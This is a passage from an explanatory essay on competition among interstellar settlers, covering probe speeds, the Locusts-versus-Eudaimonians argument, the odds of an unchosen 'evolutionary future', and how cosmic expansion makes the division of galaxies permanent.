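Sandberg also found that reaching top speed uses very little of what the settlers gain. One solar system, converted entirely into probes and launch energy, could send about 54,000 tons to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed. (He gives a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Sending one ton to each would use about six times the mass of the Earth.

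Using more energy to speed up a probe soon stops helping. After ten billion light years, a probe with a gamma factor of 10,000 is only 50 years behind a ray of light that left at the same moment, so burning a whole galaxy to go faster would save less than 50 years on the trip.

The one exception is when evenly matched rivals have both reached the speed limit and launch extra probes to improve their chances of winning. In the standard economic model of such a contest, two equal rivals each use up resources worth a quarter of the prize, wasting half its value between them, and ten rivals waste 90%. But rivals launching from Earth have to build their probes before they own the prize, so they can use up at most the solar system, while the prize is 20 billion galaxies. With short hops, each captured star supplies the resources for the next round, so the waste can continue all the way out.

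I think this is a stronger reason for doubting Hanson's conclusion than the small number of generations, because a faster rival can win a race in a single generation. Both reasons fail if nobody can build a probe that survives the trip between galaxies.

### Locusts and Eudaimonians

A settler who cares about anything besides expansion could still lose to one who cares only about expansion. Assadi credits the researcher Carl Shulman with first arguing, in 2012, that this disadvantage could be negligible.

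Shulman imagined two civilisations that start expanding near each other at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could do almost exactly as well by expanding as fast as the Locusts until they reached the most distant galaxies, and only then using their resources for happy lives.

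On the way, the Locusts' and Eudaimonians' probes would differ only in their instructions for what to do afterwards. Any probe has to carry an enormous library of star maps and engineering knowledge, so the Eudaimonians' extra instructions might add a billionth to its data and slow it by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

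How much that hundredth matters depends on where and when the two civilisations start. If they start ten light years apart, the slower one still keeps nearly half of the galaxies, because its handicap would have to be about 600 times larger before the Locusts could enclose it within the reachable universe. If they start from the same planet on the same day with otherwise identical probes, the Locusts arrive everywhere slightly earlier. A six-day head start would let the Eudaimonians reach every galaxy first, and random differences between the probes would matter more than either the handicap or the head start.

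Shulman's argument depends on the reachable universe being finite. In an endless universe, a side that was faster by even a trillionth would eventually surround the slower one and take nearly everything beyond it. In ours, the race ends before that happens. Extra speed also wins less territory as the remaining galaxies fill up, so the Eudaimonians could stop their most wasteful spending well before the end.

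The Eudaimonians would have to be very patient, since reaching even half of the galaxies takes tens of billions of years. They would also need defence to be easy. If the Locusts can attack settled galaxies using few resources, the Eudaimonians can never stop putting their own resources into war and use them for happy lives instead.

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that people can burn resources for different reasons. Sometimes everyone racing wants to use the galaxies for something later and would prefer a slower, less wasteful race. An agreement that everyone trusted would solve that problem. Locusts don't want to save anything, so no such agreement would appeal to them.

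Carlsmith is mainly worried about Locusts, imagined competitors that would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. People who are hopeful about competition often assume that decent parties can copy whatever ruthless ones do, which is called the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption holds between someone who wants happy lives and someone who wants paperclips, since they can fight in exactly the same way and differ only in what they do with the winnings. But neither would copy a Locust, because both want to use the galaxy it burns.

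This is possible in principle, but Sandberg's figures suggest that the Locusts would gain little from it. A probe at 99% of light speed can't go more than about 1% faster however much the Locusts burn, and getting most of that 1% takes a tiny fraction of one star. Burning more for extra speed would be worthwhile only if small differences in speed decided who got whole galaxies, or if the settlers travelled in short hops. One reader of the talk, who thought defence would probably dominate in space, guessed that letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value.

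### A future that nobody chose

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition leads to a world almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may be an early example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so there were more of them, and they won the fights over territory. Early farmers were also sicker and worse fed, and nobody had decided that humanity should live that way.

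In space, settlers who wanted resources only to make more settlers could gradually outcompete those who also wanted them for other things. The same might happen to digital minds. They could copy and modify themselves easily, and the ones that were best at their jobs would multiply. Assadi cites Bostrom's extreme case, in which the minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete.

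Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination among many parties or a strong advantage for defence could each prevent this. A government could ban practices that help one party and hurt everyone. Coordination could do the same without a central authority, as when the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey shared out their fishing grounds by lot and policed the system themselves. An advantage for defence would make agreement unnecessary, because a party that nobody can conquer can ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese, kept their way of life because farmers long had no ships that could reach them.

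If competition wins whenever all three are missing, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Assadi doesn't offer any estimates. Even odds at each step give 12.5%. With even odds on the first two and an 80% chance that defence is strong enough, the result is 5%. To get below 1%, someone would have to be almost 80% sure of each safeguard on average.

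A leader's empire could have versions of all three. Home would govern until the frontier passed beyond its control, shared instructions in the probes could coordinate the settlers, and strong defences would let each settlement ignore the others. Any one of these could preserve the aims set at launch, though defence would protect them only in settlements that still held them when attack became hopeless. Assadi adds that settlers might have to give up consumption for a long time to secure a defensible position, and isn't sure they would.

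Sandberg's reply to Hanson suggests a possibility that Assadi's formula omits. If settlers travel in long jumps, they could finish spreading before selection had changed them much. They would then fill the universe with roughly the aims they left home with, even without governance, coordination or strong defence. The formula's minimum is therefore too high for anyone who thinks long jumps are feasible.

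### How the division becomes permanent

If dark energy stays as it is, the expansion of the universe will eventually stop anyone from taking galaxies in another cluster. On a map that expands with the universe, the region that a new probe can reach keeps shrinking, and eventually its radius will halve about every 12 billion years. The following table, calculated for this report, shows how long someone here could wait to send a signal, or a probe at nearly light speed, and still have it reach a given galaxy.

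| Distance of the galaxy today | Last chance to send something there |
|---|---|
| 10 billion light years | 8 billion years from now |
| 1 billion light years | 48 billion years |
| 100 million light years | 88 billion years |
| 54 million light years (the Virgo cluster) | 99 billion years |
| 10 million light years | 128 billion years |

These dates fit Sandberg's estimate that clusters will take roughly 100 billion years to lose contact with one another, while galaxies within each cluster will remain in contact.

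The winner on Earth loses influence over distant settlers much earlier. A probe has to travel out, news of its landing has to travel back, and any reply has to travel out again. Each trip uses up part of the distance that light can still cover. The winner can therefore learn of a landing only if the galaxy is now within 8.25 billion light years, half the radius of the reachable universe. The region within that distance is an eighth of the reachable volume. A reply can reach the settlers only if the galaxy is within 5.5 billion light years, a third of the radius. That region holds about 740 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. In the other 96%, the winner can never respond to anything its settlers do, whether with orders, payments or force.

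Once clusters lose contact, nobody can take one from outside. Assadi mentions this isolation as one way defence could gain a lasting advantage. If the leader and the follower hold separate clusters, neither can gain anything more from the other. Within a cluster they share, conquest, trade and treaties remain possible because ships can still travel between its stars.

Isolation also doesn't stop settlers within a cluster from changing. Sandberg's few generations cover only the trip out. The smallest stars shine for trillions of years, and in that time settlers could found, abandon and refound colonies far more often than Hanson's model requires for the fastest-spreading settlers to take over. The machines that enforce the original instructions would have to prevent this in every cluster without outside help. Where they failed, the cluster could change owners any number of times, and nobody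 in the other clusters would find out.
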